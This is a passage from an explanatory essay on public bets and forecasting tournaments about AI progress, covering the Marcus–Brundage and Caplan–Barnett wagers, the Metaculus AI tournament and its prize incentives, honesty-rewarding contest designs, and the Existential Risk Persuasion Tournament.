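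No panel seems to have ruled on any of the ten tasks. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of that year, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*. In September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number solved at "approximately zero". He is one of the bettors, and the count depends on how strictly you read words like "reliably", "bug-free" and "almost any". An AI that correctly answers 95 out of 100 questions about a new novel has arguably done that task, and so has one that writes a good legal brief nearly every time. Marcus complains that AI still makes things up, and a single invented case is enough to spoil a brief.

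A lenient panel would probably pass today's AI on the novels, biographies, briefs and code, and perhaps on the films and proofs. A pass on learning almost any video game within hours is more doubtful. That could give Brundage six or seven tasks, so he would still need at least one of the three prize-level ones. No AI has clearly written a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Scientific discovery looks like his best chance, given the new mathematical results that led Litt to concede in August 2026. The panel would then have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and how new a result must be to shift a paradigm.

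### Do charity stakes keep people honest?

Neither Marcus nor Brundage can gain money for himself. They have also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he chooses.

Suppose both men would have donated these sums anyway, and Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does a fraction v as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of 20,000 × (1 − v) dollars, and winning gains him 2,000 × (1 − v). The (1 − v) cancels, so his break-even probability is still 91%. But he has less incentive to bet honestly than he would with cash. If v is 0.8, he risks the equivalent of $4,000 to gain $400, and if both men choose the same charity, he risks nothing.

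An overconfident bettor then risks mainly public embarrassment. A long-odds offer on these terms is good evidence that Brundage was very confident, as he and Marcus both said outright, but weak evidence that his probability was above 91% rather than, say, 75%. At 75%, with v at 0.8, he would expect to lose the equivalent of only $700, which he might accept to draw attention to his forecast.

Kurzweil and Kapor chose charities to which they have closer ties. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins. Each presumably cares a good deal which charity gets the money, so their v is probably lower.

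### Caplan grades the exams

Bryan Caplan had less at stake in his bet than Brundage but far more control over the result. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. Matthew Barnett, who was by then losing his benchmark bet, thought Caplan was overlooking how quickly AI was improving and challenged him to a bet.

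Under the terms Caplan published in *AI Bet!*, Barnett has until 30 January 2029 to win. Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and loses $500 otherwise.

Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms are slightly unclear about whether he would get this back on top of his winnings, but the bet makes little sense for him otherwise. If he would, a win turns his $500 into $1,000 over six years. The same $500 would grow to $670 at 5% a year, so he needs about a 67% chance of winning to match that. The money also stays with Caplan's heirs if either man dies or can't carry out the terms.

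Caplan expected that by 2029 an AI would get about as many As as Bs. An AI with a 50% chance of an A on each exam would have only an 11% chance of getting at least five As on six exams. It would need about a 74% chance of an A on each exam to give Barnett an even chance of winning the bet.

Caplan writes and grades the exams, so he could in principle choose questions that are difficult for AI. To guard against this, Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to someone else they both accept, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. Barnett had little reason to object to Tabarrok, who had recently told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students.

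### GPT-4 gets an A

OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months after the bet began. A reader gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe.

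Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, which included the answers, but knowledgeable friends told him that it had no new training data. In April he tried an exam that it could not have seen. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class, and quoted the biblical story of doubting Thomas.

Barnett, who had bet on the AI, was the stricter grader. According to *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he ran the first exam himself, tried to imitate Caplan's nitpicking and gave GPT-4 66. He and Caplan graded different answers, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, but their standards also seem to have differed. In the question on the minimum wage, both runs made mistakes about supply and demand, yet Caplan gave 17 points out of 20 and Barnett gave 8. An A required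 only 60, so a slightly harsher grader could have given Barnett's run a B.

GPT-4 did far worse on another economist's exam questions that spring. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester, where the older ChatGPT had scored zero. A sceptic betting on that exam would have seemed likely to win in the same month that Caplan seemed likely to lose his bet. Several of Caplan's questions ask what a particular author argued, and GPT-4 handled these well. It did worse when it had to work out the effect of a policy.

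By July 2023 Caplan thought Barnett would probably win, but neither man seems to have announced a settlement. A win for Barnett would end what he described as Caplan's run of 24 straight wins. However, the bet is about taking exams, and one of Caplan's readers pointed out that exams have little in common with the skills people need at work.

### From exams to economic growth

Caplan then made a second bet with Barnett, on whether AI would transform the economy. Under the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan loses if gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. He would then owe Barnett whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 is worth by that time. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested the same way. Barnett breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. The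 bet is off if either man dies before it is settled.

Paying in shares offsets some of the value that money might lose after transformative AI. If explosive growth makes a dollar worth a tenth as much to Barnett, but makes shares worth ten times as much as they would otherwise be, his break-even probability stays at 20%. If the bet were a fixed $2,000 against his $500, it would be 71%.

Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders at the same odds. Barnett also wins that bet if world energy consumption jumps by 30%, so Caplan got slightly better terms than Sanders. Barnett argued that companies can copy AI workers much faster than people can raise children. Caplan answered that shortages, slow distribution and above all politics would get in the way. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade, though he would have to pay if output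 jumped by only 30%.

A bet on a statistic leaves less to the judge than a bet on an exam, but someone still has to decide what counts as output. In his later bet with Holden Karnofsky, Caplan promised to include production that official figures miss, such as factories that AIs run in space for their own purposes. Caplan judges the bet himself, which favours him, but the standard favours Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output has passed one of the thresholds. If either man dies, the money is no longer owed, but a backup judge, with Tabarrok first in line, will still name a winner.

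Five people made a bet in August 2026 and tried to leave as little as possible to opinion. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that American output per person, after inflation, will be at least 15% above its previous peak in some quarter by the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, so MacAskill's side again breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%.

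They use a named government data series and count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AIs. If the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. A neutral arbiter will decide only if the result is ambiguous or disputed, for example because the government has stopped publishing the series. Nobody has set money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

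Four of the five would receive cash. If MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. But MacAskill can win only once explosive growth has begun, when money for AI safety may come too late to do much good.

### Offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has had less success getting Elon Musk to bet. In 2022, after Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus challenged him with the five-task list. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) soon raised the stakes in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against that, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million. Marcus put the larger offer to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. He offered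 $1 million again after Musk predicted in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says Musk did not respond to either $1 million offer.

Marcus suspects that Musk makes such predictions to drive up share prices. Musk's silence is weak evidence for this, because a sincere billionaire would probably ignore the offer too. To someone with $100 billion, $1 million matters about as much as $1 does to someone with $100,000, and accepting would give a critic years of publicity. If 95% of sincere company leaders and 99% of insincere ones would ignore the offer, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Musk was insincere should raise that to about 51%. The offers are only slightly better evidence about Marcus, because making an offer carries little risk when the other person is unlikely to accept.

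Some believers offer stakes of their own. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as false and Musk's as "mostly false", since AI was much better at some things than at others. Musk gave no test that a judge could apply, so a bet on his forecast would have needed a list like the one Marcus and Brundage wrote.

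A company leader can also have good reason to refuse a bet on a forecast that is nearly right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else expected too little. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. A leader with that record would lose most bets on their own dates, even though their forecasts were more useful than those of the sceptics who bet against them.

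## The Metaculus AI progress tournament and its $50,000 in prizes

Unlike the bets above, the tournament Metaculus opened in December 2020 asked for exact probabilities on a long list of questions about AI. Anyone could enter, and the prizes totalled $50,000. The organisers called it a proof of concept in their LessWrong announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*. They hoped to collect a very large set of forecasts and combine them into a map of the future of AI. Their advisers included Miles Brundage, who later made the ten-task bet with Gary Marcus.

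Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts, as Javier Prieto explains in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). It also hired another forecasting company, Hypermind, to work with Metaculus. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists the contract at $121,124. Hypermind ran its own competition from February to April 2021, with 26 questions and about $7,000 in prizes, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. If the contract included no other prize money, about 6% of its value went to forecasters.

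### Three rounds and a prize table

The questions covered four topics: the best score on an AI benchmark by a given date; computing power, such as the performance per dollar of graphics chips; the number of papers researchers would post in some branch of machine learning; and economic figures, such as the market value of technology companies. For numerical questions, entrants gave a probability distribution over the possible values.

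There were three rounds of about 30 questions each. Metaculus paid the top five forecasters in each round, the top five over all three rounds, and the writers of the five best essays:

| Prize | What it covered | First place | Fifth place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | Questions six months ahead | $2,200 | $900 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | Questions one year ahead | $3,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
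| Deep Learning | Questions two years ahead | $2,500 | $900 | $7,500 |
| Bayes | All three rounds | $7,500 | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Dreyfus | Essays | $2,250 | $500 | $6,500 |

Metaculus awarded the forecasting prizes by rank alone. Whoever came sixth got nothing, however close the scores were, and someone who came first in everything would have won $15,200 of the $43,500 in forecasting prizes. Entrants had to answer every question in a round to win a prize for that round, and every question in the tournament to win the Bayes Prize.

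Metaculus ranked forecasters using its usual points system, which rewarded accuracy both in absolute terms and relative to other forecasters. It averaged each person's points over the time that a question was open, which rewarded forecasting early and updating when there was news. Metaculus told entrants that reporting their true beliefs would maximize their expected score. This was good advice for scoring points, but not necessarily for winning prizes, because those were awarded by rank.

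The announcement said the tournament would end in April 2021. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the end date as 1 May 2023, which makes sense if the organisers had to wait for the answers to the two-year questions.

### The long-range questions

Each round also included longer-range questions, usually about events more than two years away. These were the closest the tournament came to asking for people's timelines. They did not count towards the prizes, because the answers would come only after Metaculus had ranked and paid the entrants, but entrants had to answer them to qualify. Metaculus wanted forecasts over many periods so that it could study how accuracy changes with how far ahead people forecast, and it told entrants that the long-range questions might be the most important.

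Someone who only wanted the money had every reason to fill in these answers as fast as possible, for example by copying the median of the forecasts already on the page. Metaculus promised to keep track of everyone's accuracy, so a careful forecaster could hope for some credit several years later, but that is a much weaker incentive than $7,500. The incentives were weakest on the questions that mattered most for the argument about when transformative AI will arrive.

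Metaculus named its essay prize after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote about the limits of AI, and took entries from February to April 2022. Each essay had to use at least three Metaculus forecasts to discuss the medium or long-term future of AI, especially when transformative AI might arrive. According to Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, the judges gave two-thirds of the marks for quality, which included originality and clear writing, and one-third for relevance.

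More than 20 people or teams entered, and Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* summarises the five winning essays. Ege Erdil, whose later median for the automation of remote work was 2045, wrote two of them. In one, he gave a 50% chance that world output would double in a single year before it doubled over any four-year period, the question that divided Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the other, he used the history of economic growth to estimate that the world economy would probably double about ten more times before its growth sped up sharply. At 3% growth a year, that would take more than 230 years. He thought that expecting the change within about 20 years would require evidence six times as likely if the change was coming soon as if it was not, and that AI progress had not yet provided evidence that strong.

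Another winner, steven0461, looked at ways the world could reach 2050 without transformative AI. The most likely was that transformative AI would need much more computing power than people expected (21%), followed by governments or others agreeing to hold it back (16%) and a catastrophe happening first (14%).

Marius Hobbhahn's essay is the most useful evidence about the quality of long-range forecasts. He found that Metaculus users predicted a slow takeoff on questions about the economy or science in general, and a fast one on questions directly about transformative AI. Different people may have answered the different questions, so individual forecasters may not have been inconsistent. But someone with money at stake on both questions would have had a reason to notice the conflict and forecast against one of the answers.

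The essay prizes could not replace payment for accuracy, because the judges chose the winners in 2022, decades before anyone could know whether Erdil was right about the economy. A good argument for the wrong date would have earned just as much as one for the right date.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Prieto's analysis covers this tournament, although Prieto dates the commission to 2019, more than a year before the tournament opened. The evidence is that Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel, the four kinds of question match the themes in Hypermind's contract, and Prieto treats a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020 separately.

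By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto scored Metaculus' own combined forecast, which gives some forecasters more weight than others, as it stood when each question closed. The logarithmic score used here is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range of possible values. Each additional point means the forecast put twice as much probability near the true value.

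The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions (those with a numerical range of answers) on Metaculus. In terms of probability, the tournament's forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much weight near the right answer as a flat guess, which spreads probability evenly over the range. The figure for forecasts on the rest of the site was about 4.5 times. Roughly 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat guess.

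Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, thought this made the forecasters look worse than they were. He pointed out in the discussion under Prieto's post that many of these questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for Metaculus. A forecast from the day a question closes will naturally look better if the answer comes the following week. He also showed that 70% is better than it sounds. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a guess that gives all eleven totals equal probability only two times in three, because it assigns a lower probability to some totals, such as 2 and 12.

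Neither point fully explains the gap. Mühlbacher expected a fairer comparison to give similar results, and an earlier Metaculus analysis of 152 AI questions found that forecasters did better than chance on them but worse than on other subjects. AI may be hard to forecast. Within the tournament, forecasts for about two years ahead scored as well as those for less than one year ahead.

Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about the economic figures, though that could have been chance. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked unbiased.

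Prieto was rightly wary of concluding that AI was getting better at tests faster than people expected while having less effect on the world. The supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and some don't even contain the chips that AI uses. Paper counts over six months depend a lot on when conferences set their deadlines. The largest forecasting errors on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, neither of which has much to do with progress in AI.

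The finding about benchmarks is stronger. Prieto was about 80% confident that the forecasters really had underestimated progress on them, and Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet by making the same mistake. Prieto expected people to learn from it, and Metaculus soon opened a question on whether its forecasters would keep underestimating progress.

### Did the money help?

The earlier questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, seem to offer a comparison with the tournament. Metaculus put them on a separate part of its site and didn't advertise them on the main one. The forecasters were a mix of its best users and AI safety experts. Their average log score on continuous questions was 1.766, which means they typically gave the true outcome 3.4 times the probability density that a uniform distribution would. Forecasts in the tournament, which offered $50,000 in prizes, scored much worse.

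This does not show that prizes are useless or harmful. The earlier group was chosen from people likely to be good at the task, whereas the tournament was open to everyone. The questions were also different, and nobody knows which set was harder. The earlier forecasts covered a different period, before the pandemic disrupted chip prices. These differences are a bigger problem for the comparison than luck. Only 11 of the earlier continuous questions had resolved, but judging by how much scores varied in the tournament, the gap is probably too large to be pure luck.

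To isolate the effect of money, an organiser would have to give similar people the same questions and choose at random who could win a prize. Even then, the experiment would measure only the effect of the prizes on offer, which were small for the amount of work.

### Nine dollars an hour

If we assume that 100 people entered and each spent half an hour on every one of the 111 questions, they worked 5,550 hours in total, and the $50,000 in prizes comes to about $9 an hour. Without the essay money, which nobody could win by forecasting, it comes to just under $8 an hour.

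Half an hour per question is not long for a careful forecaster, who might want to look up past scores on a benchmark, check whether anyone had a better model on the way, fit a trend, decide how wide to make the distribution, and then come back when a new paper appeared. If everyone spent a full hour on each question, average winnings would fall to $4.50 an hour, because the prize pool is fixed. Paying 100 people $50 an hour for half an hour on each question would cost about $280,000.

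The number of entrants matters just as much. Prieto counted between 25 and 100 forecasters per question. If one question had only 25, at most 25 people can have answered every question, which was the condition for the Bayes Prize. If 25 people each worked 55 hours and split the whole $50,000 evenly, they would earn about $36 an hour. That is a decent wage, but an entrant could not have known in advance how few people would finish, and most of the 25 would still have won nothing.

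People also forecast for fun, practice or reputation, and many spend long hours on sites that pay nothing. The prize money may have drawn some of them to questions they would otherwise have skipped. But an average of $9 an hour, paid to a handful of winners up to two years later, cannot have persuaded many AI researchers to take time off work.

### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

When a tournament pays forecasters by rank, an honest forecast is often a bad way to win. Suppose 100 entrants compete for one prize on five independent questions, each with a true 70% chance of a yes. If everyone forecasts 70%, they all tie and each gets 1% of the prize. If one entrant forecasts 99% on all five while the rest stay honest, that entrant has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of winning alone because all five answers are yes.

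Under the quadratic penalty, the exaggerator has a worse expected score than the honest entrants. But finishing last is no worse than finishing second, so only the chance of coming first matters. With a $7,500 prize, an honest entrant wins an average of $75, while the exaggerator wins an average of about $1,260.

A smaller exaggeration works even better here:

| Report on all five questions | Expected penalty per question | Expected share of the prize |
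|---|---|---|
| 70% (the truth) | 0.21 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.29 | 17% |

Someone who writes 80% beats the honest entrants whenever at least four of the five answers are yes. This depends on everybody else writing exactly 70%, which real people would never do. If their forecasts were scattered between 60% and 80%, the exaggerator would have to give a more extreme forecast to stand out, and would win less often.

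*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who disagree about a single event. One thinks the event is 80% likely, the other 90%, and the better score wins. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

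Some competitors do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf won the data-science site Kaggle's 2017 contest on American college basketball by modelling both the games and what the other entrants were likely to submit. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, since those places won prizes.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, tried to measure the temptation to distort forecasts with simulated tournaments. In one, a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability distribution for each of five numerical questions, competed against 30 others who made errors. When answering honestly, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

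Another simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and four groups of forecasters. Forecasters in the most successful group randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100% on the question they were least certain about. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including forecasters with little skill, some of whom got lucky.

Luck matters less when a tournament has more questions, so forecasters gain less by exaggerating. Sempere and Lawsen found that the gain from distorting a numerical answer mostly disappeared after about ten questions. The Metaculus tournament had about 30 per round, so the incentive to exaggerate was probably modest, though larger than it would have been with 30 independent questions. A jump in computing power or a much better model would affect many of the answers at once, and correlated questions are less effective at separating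 skill from luck.

Nobody seems to have shown that people in this tournament exaggerated. But Prieto found that when the combined forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the true value falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. People trying to stand out would produce that pattern, but so would people who were honestly overconfident.

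### Secrets, skipped questions and fake rivals

Sempere and Lawsen also criticised this tournament by name because it discouraged people from sharing what they knew. An entrant who posted a useful link helped everyone else catch up. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less, especially when money was at stake, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Eight of the top ten had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. After a quiet first round, the organisers required at least three comments from anyone seeking a prize in the next two rounds, but entrants could meet this requirement without sharing anything valuable.

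The rule that entrants must answer every question also stopped them from skipping difficult ones, which can improve a forecaster's rank on a site that uses the average quadratic penalty. Someone with an average of 0.09 should skip any question where the true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer would make their average worse. But the rule also made people answer questions they knew nothing about, including the long-range ones that had no effect on the prizes.

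A cheat could also open extra accounts and fill them with terrible forecasts, which would make the main account look better by comparison. Metaculus allowed only one account per person and required winners to prove their identity.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest several remedies. They point out some of the costs themselves, and others are easy to see:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would cost |
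|---|---|---|
| Draw winners by lottery, with more tickets for better scores | Exaggeration | Little reward for effort if the tickets are nearly equal, and a return to exaggeration if they are very unequal |
| Spread the prizes over many more questions | Luck and exaggeration | More work for the same money |
| Pay a group for the accuracy of its joint forecast | Secrecy | Members can leave the work to each other |
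| Keep the winners anonymous | Exaggeration for the sake of fame | Larger prizes, to make up for the lost reputation |
| Have some people gather information and others forecast | Secrecy | Forecasters still gain by hiding the best comments from rivals |
| Pay people partly for improving the combined forecast | Secrecy | The organiser can't know the total bill in advance |

The last of these works only if people are paid directly according to their score. If the organiser uses the score to divide a fixed pool, one person's gain is again another's loss, and people no longer have that reason to cooperate. The need for direct payment is a serious drawback, because funders like to know what they will have to pay.

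### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues worked out the lottery in detail. They first proved that a contest with a single prize can't always make honesty strictly the best choice unless it picks the winner partly at random. They then designed one that does. Each of n entrants starts with an equal chance of winning, and the organiser adjusts it according to how they did against the others:

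chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The score can come from any proper scoring rule that gives values between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the quadratic penalty. If there are several questions, the organiser averages each entrant's chances of winning over all of them. Entrants can't affect other people's scores, so they can improve their chances only by improving their own expected score, and they do that best by reporting their honest forecasts.

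This makes exaggeration a mistake on the five questions above. An entrant who writes 99% while everyone else writes 70% has a 0.92% chance of winning, compared with 1% for being honest. With a $7,500 prize, the difference is worth only about $6 in expected winnings. Even someone who knew all five answers in advance would have only a 1.21% chance, worth about $16 more than an honest forecast. No entrant can have more than twice an equal share, which for 100 people means 2%.

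That seems a poor reward for weeks of work, but a better design may not exist. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasting is more likely to pick the more accurate of two forecasters on a single question.

They also have a second method, for contests with many questions. The organiser holds a separate lottery for each question, and the person who wins the most lotteries gets the prize. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. But with 100 entrants, even someone who knew every answer would need more than 10,000 questions like these to have a 50% chance of winning.

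For honesty to be guaranteed as the best strategy under the second method, the questions must also be independent, meaning that learning the answer to one would not change anyone's forecast for another. Questions about AI progress are far from independent. Neither method can use the pure logarithmic score, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm.

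Organisers could drop the contest and pay each forecaster according to their own score, but they seldom do. Witkowski and colleagues explain that one large prize attracts more attention than a hundred small payments and is easier to administer. They add that an open site would have to pay people for signing up and guessing, unless it could take money from those who did badly.

### What Metaculus does now

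Metaculus no longer awards prizes by rank. In 2021 it began dividing prize pools in proportion to the exponential of each person's score, multiplied by the share of the time they had a forecast in place. This concentrated the money too much. Sylvain reports in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that one person took more than 90% of the pool in some tournaments, and that people who had fallen behind lost interest.

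Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each person's "peer scores", which measure how much better or worse they did than the other forecasters on each question. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. The rest share the prize pool in proportion to the square of their totals. In Sylvain's example, three people with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 divide $1,000 into $762, $190 and $48.

Sylvain describes in *New Tournament Scoring* how Metaculus chose this formula by testing several options on old tournaments. Paying in proportion to the total would have given everyone a very small amount. Squaring the total would have given the best forecaster an average of 21% of the pool and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the exponential formula. The drawback is a harsher penalty for lateness, as someone who joins halfway through now gets about 25% of what they would have won by starting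 on time, down from 39%.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The condition matters because squaring the total score rewards variation as well as skill. The expected square of the total equals the square of the expected total plus the variance of the total. Suppose a forecaster gains 10 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Over five independent questions, variance contributes five times as much to the expected square as skill does, so taking risks is a good way to win money. Over 100 questions, variance contributes only a quarter as much as skill, because skill's contribution grows with the square of the number of questions and variance grows only in proportion to it.

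This formula would still reward exaggeration in the example with five questions and 100 entrants. If all five answers were yes, which again happens 17% of the time, the person who wrote 99% would have the only positive total and take the whole pool. This is an extreme case because the honest entrants all agree, so none of them can win prize money by outscoring the others.

Metaculus partly addresses some of the other problems. It often hides the combined forecast when a question first opens, so that people can't copy it. It also avoids a scoring fault that Sempere and Lawsen found in a rival site, Good Judgment Open, where a question that ended early counted as if it had run its full length. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question stays open for a year. On Good Judgment Open, the best-scoring forecast for the first two weeks would have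 been 74%. Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time between an early answer and the planned closing date, which encourages honest forecasts but puzzles people who were right and got very few points.

The pay has not improved much. Metaculus announced that the Metaculus Cup offers $5,000 for four months of forecasting, with about four new questions a week. Assuming again 100 entrants and half an hour per question, that is about $1.50 an hour. *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), an annual contest with Scott Alexander's blog, has a $10,000 pool and reduces the work by basing prizes on the forecasts that stand on one day in January. Since June 2025, Metaculus has paid no prizes below $50 and has given that money to people with higher scores.

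Some forecasters are now AI systems. In the first months of 2026, 173 bots competed in a Metaculus tournament with 297 scored questions, all of which had answers by May. Bots do not need an hourly wage, so they could make careful forecasting much cheaper, but their owners would find it no easier than human forecasters do to collect winnings on a question that resolves far in the future.

One way Metaculus pays for longer forecasts is by holding back some of the prize money. Its tournament on statistics from Our World in Data set aside $8,000 for one-year questions and another $8,000 for three-year questions, payable in 2027. A biosecurity tournament reserved $10,000 for questions about 2032. A delay of a few years reduces a prize's value only a little. At 5% interest a year, $8,000 paid two years late is worth about $7,260.

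The delay would be a much bigger problem for a question about transformative AI in 2045. Forecasters would have to trust that Metaculus would still exist and have their details, and $8,000 paid 20 years from now is worth only about $3,000 today at the same rate. The organiser could invest the prize money to make up for the lost value, but people who expect AI to transform the world by 2030 would still have little use for a prize in 2045. The forecasters with the most reason to work hard on the question would therefore be those who expected the world to stay fairly normal until then.

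## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: paying for forecasts that cannot yet be checked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran a tournament with questions reaching as far as 2100. The institute could not wait that long to pay for accuracy, so it mostly rewarded people for other things it could check much sooner.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to human survival in general, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. They answered 59 questions on subjects ranging from AI benchmark scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

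### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for further debate. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts again. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

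Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that most of the prize money was for things such as persuading other participants, accurately forecasting intermediate events like a small pandemic, and guessing what other participants would forecast, rather than for predicting extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, not just arguments that persuaded them.

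Scoring the extinction forecasts directly would have worked badly even if the institute could have waited until 2100. Nobody can collect a prize after extinction, so someone who cared only about the money would write 0%. Honest forecasters would also have little reason to choose their number carefully. If the penalty were $10,000 times the squared error and people survived, someone who wrote 3% would lose $9 and someone who wrote 0.4% would lose 16 cents.

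Those two numbers are close to the groups' actual forecasts. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The institute reports the totals for all causes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts gave 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while superforecasters gave 1% and 9%.

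*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in the discussions, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought participants' effort was spread across too many questions. He wanted to argue about when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass the human level, but the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and to look at others too. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was hype. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only part of the tournament.

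The tournament also took a lot of work, typically dozens of hours per participant according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. At that rate, the 59 questions would take about 88 hours before any discussion. This person often waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the question by then, and never felt much connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been unusual. In the expert group, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

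Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. The effect was probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to very small probabilities, but the institute had not tested this.

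### Predicting other people's predictions

Reciprocal scoring means paying people to predict what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions whose answers come too late or never come at all, such as how many lives a policy saved. It works like this:

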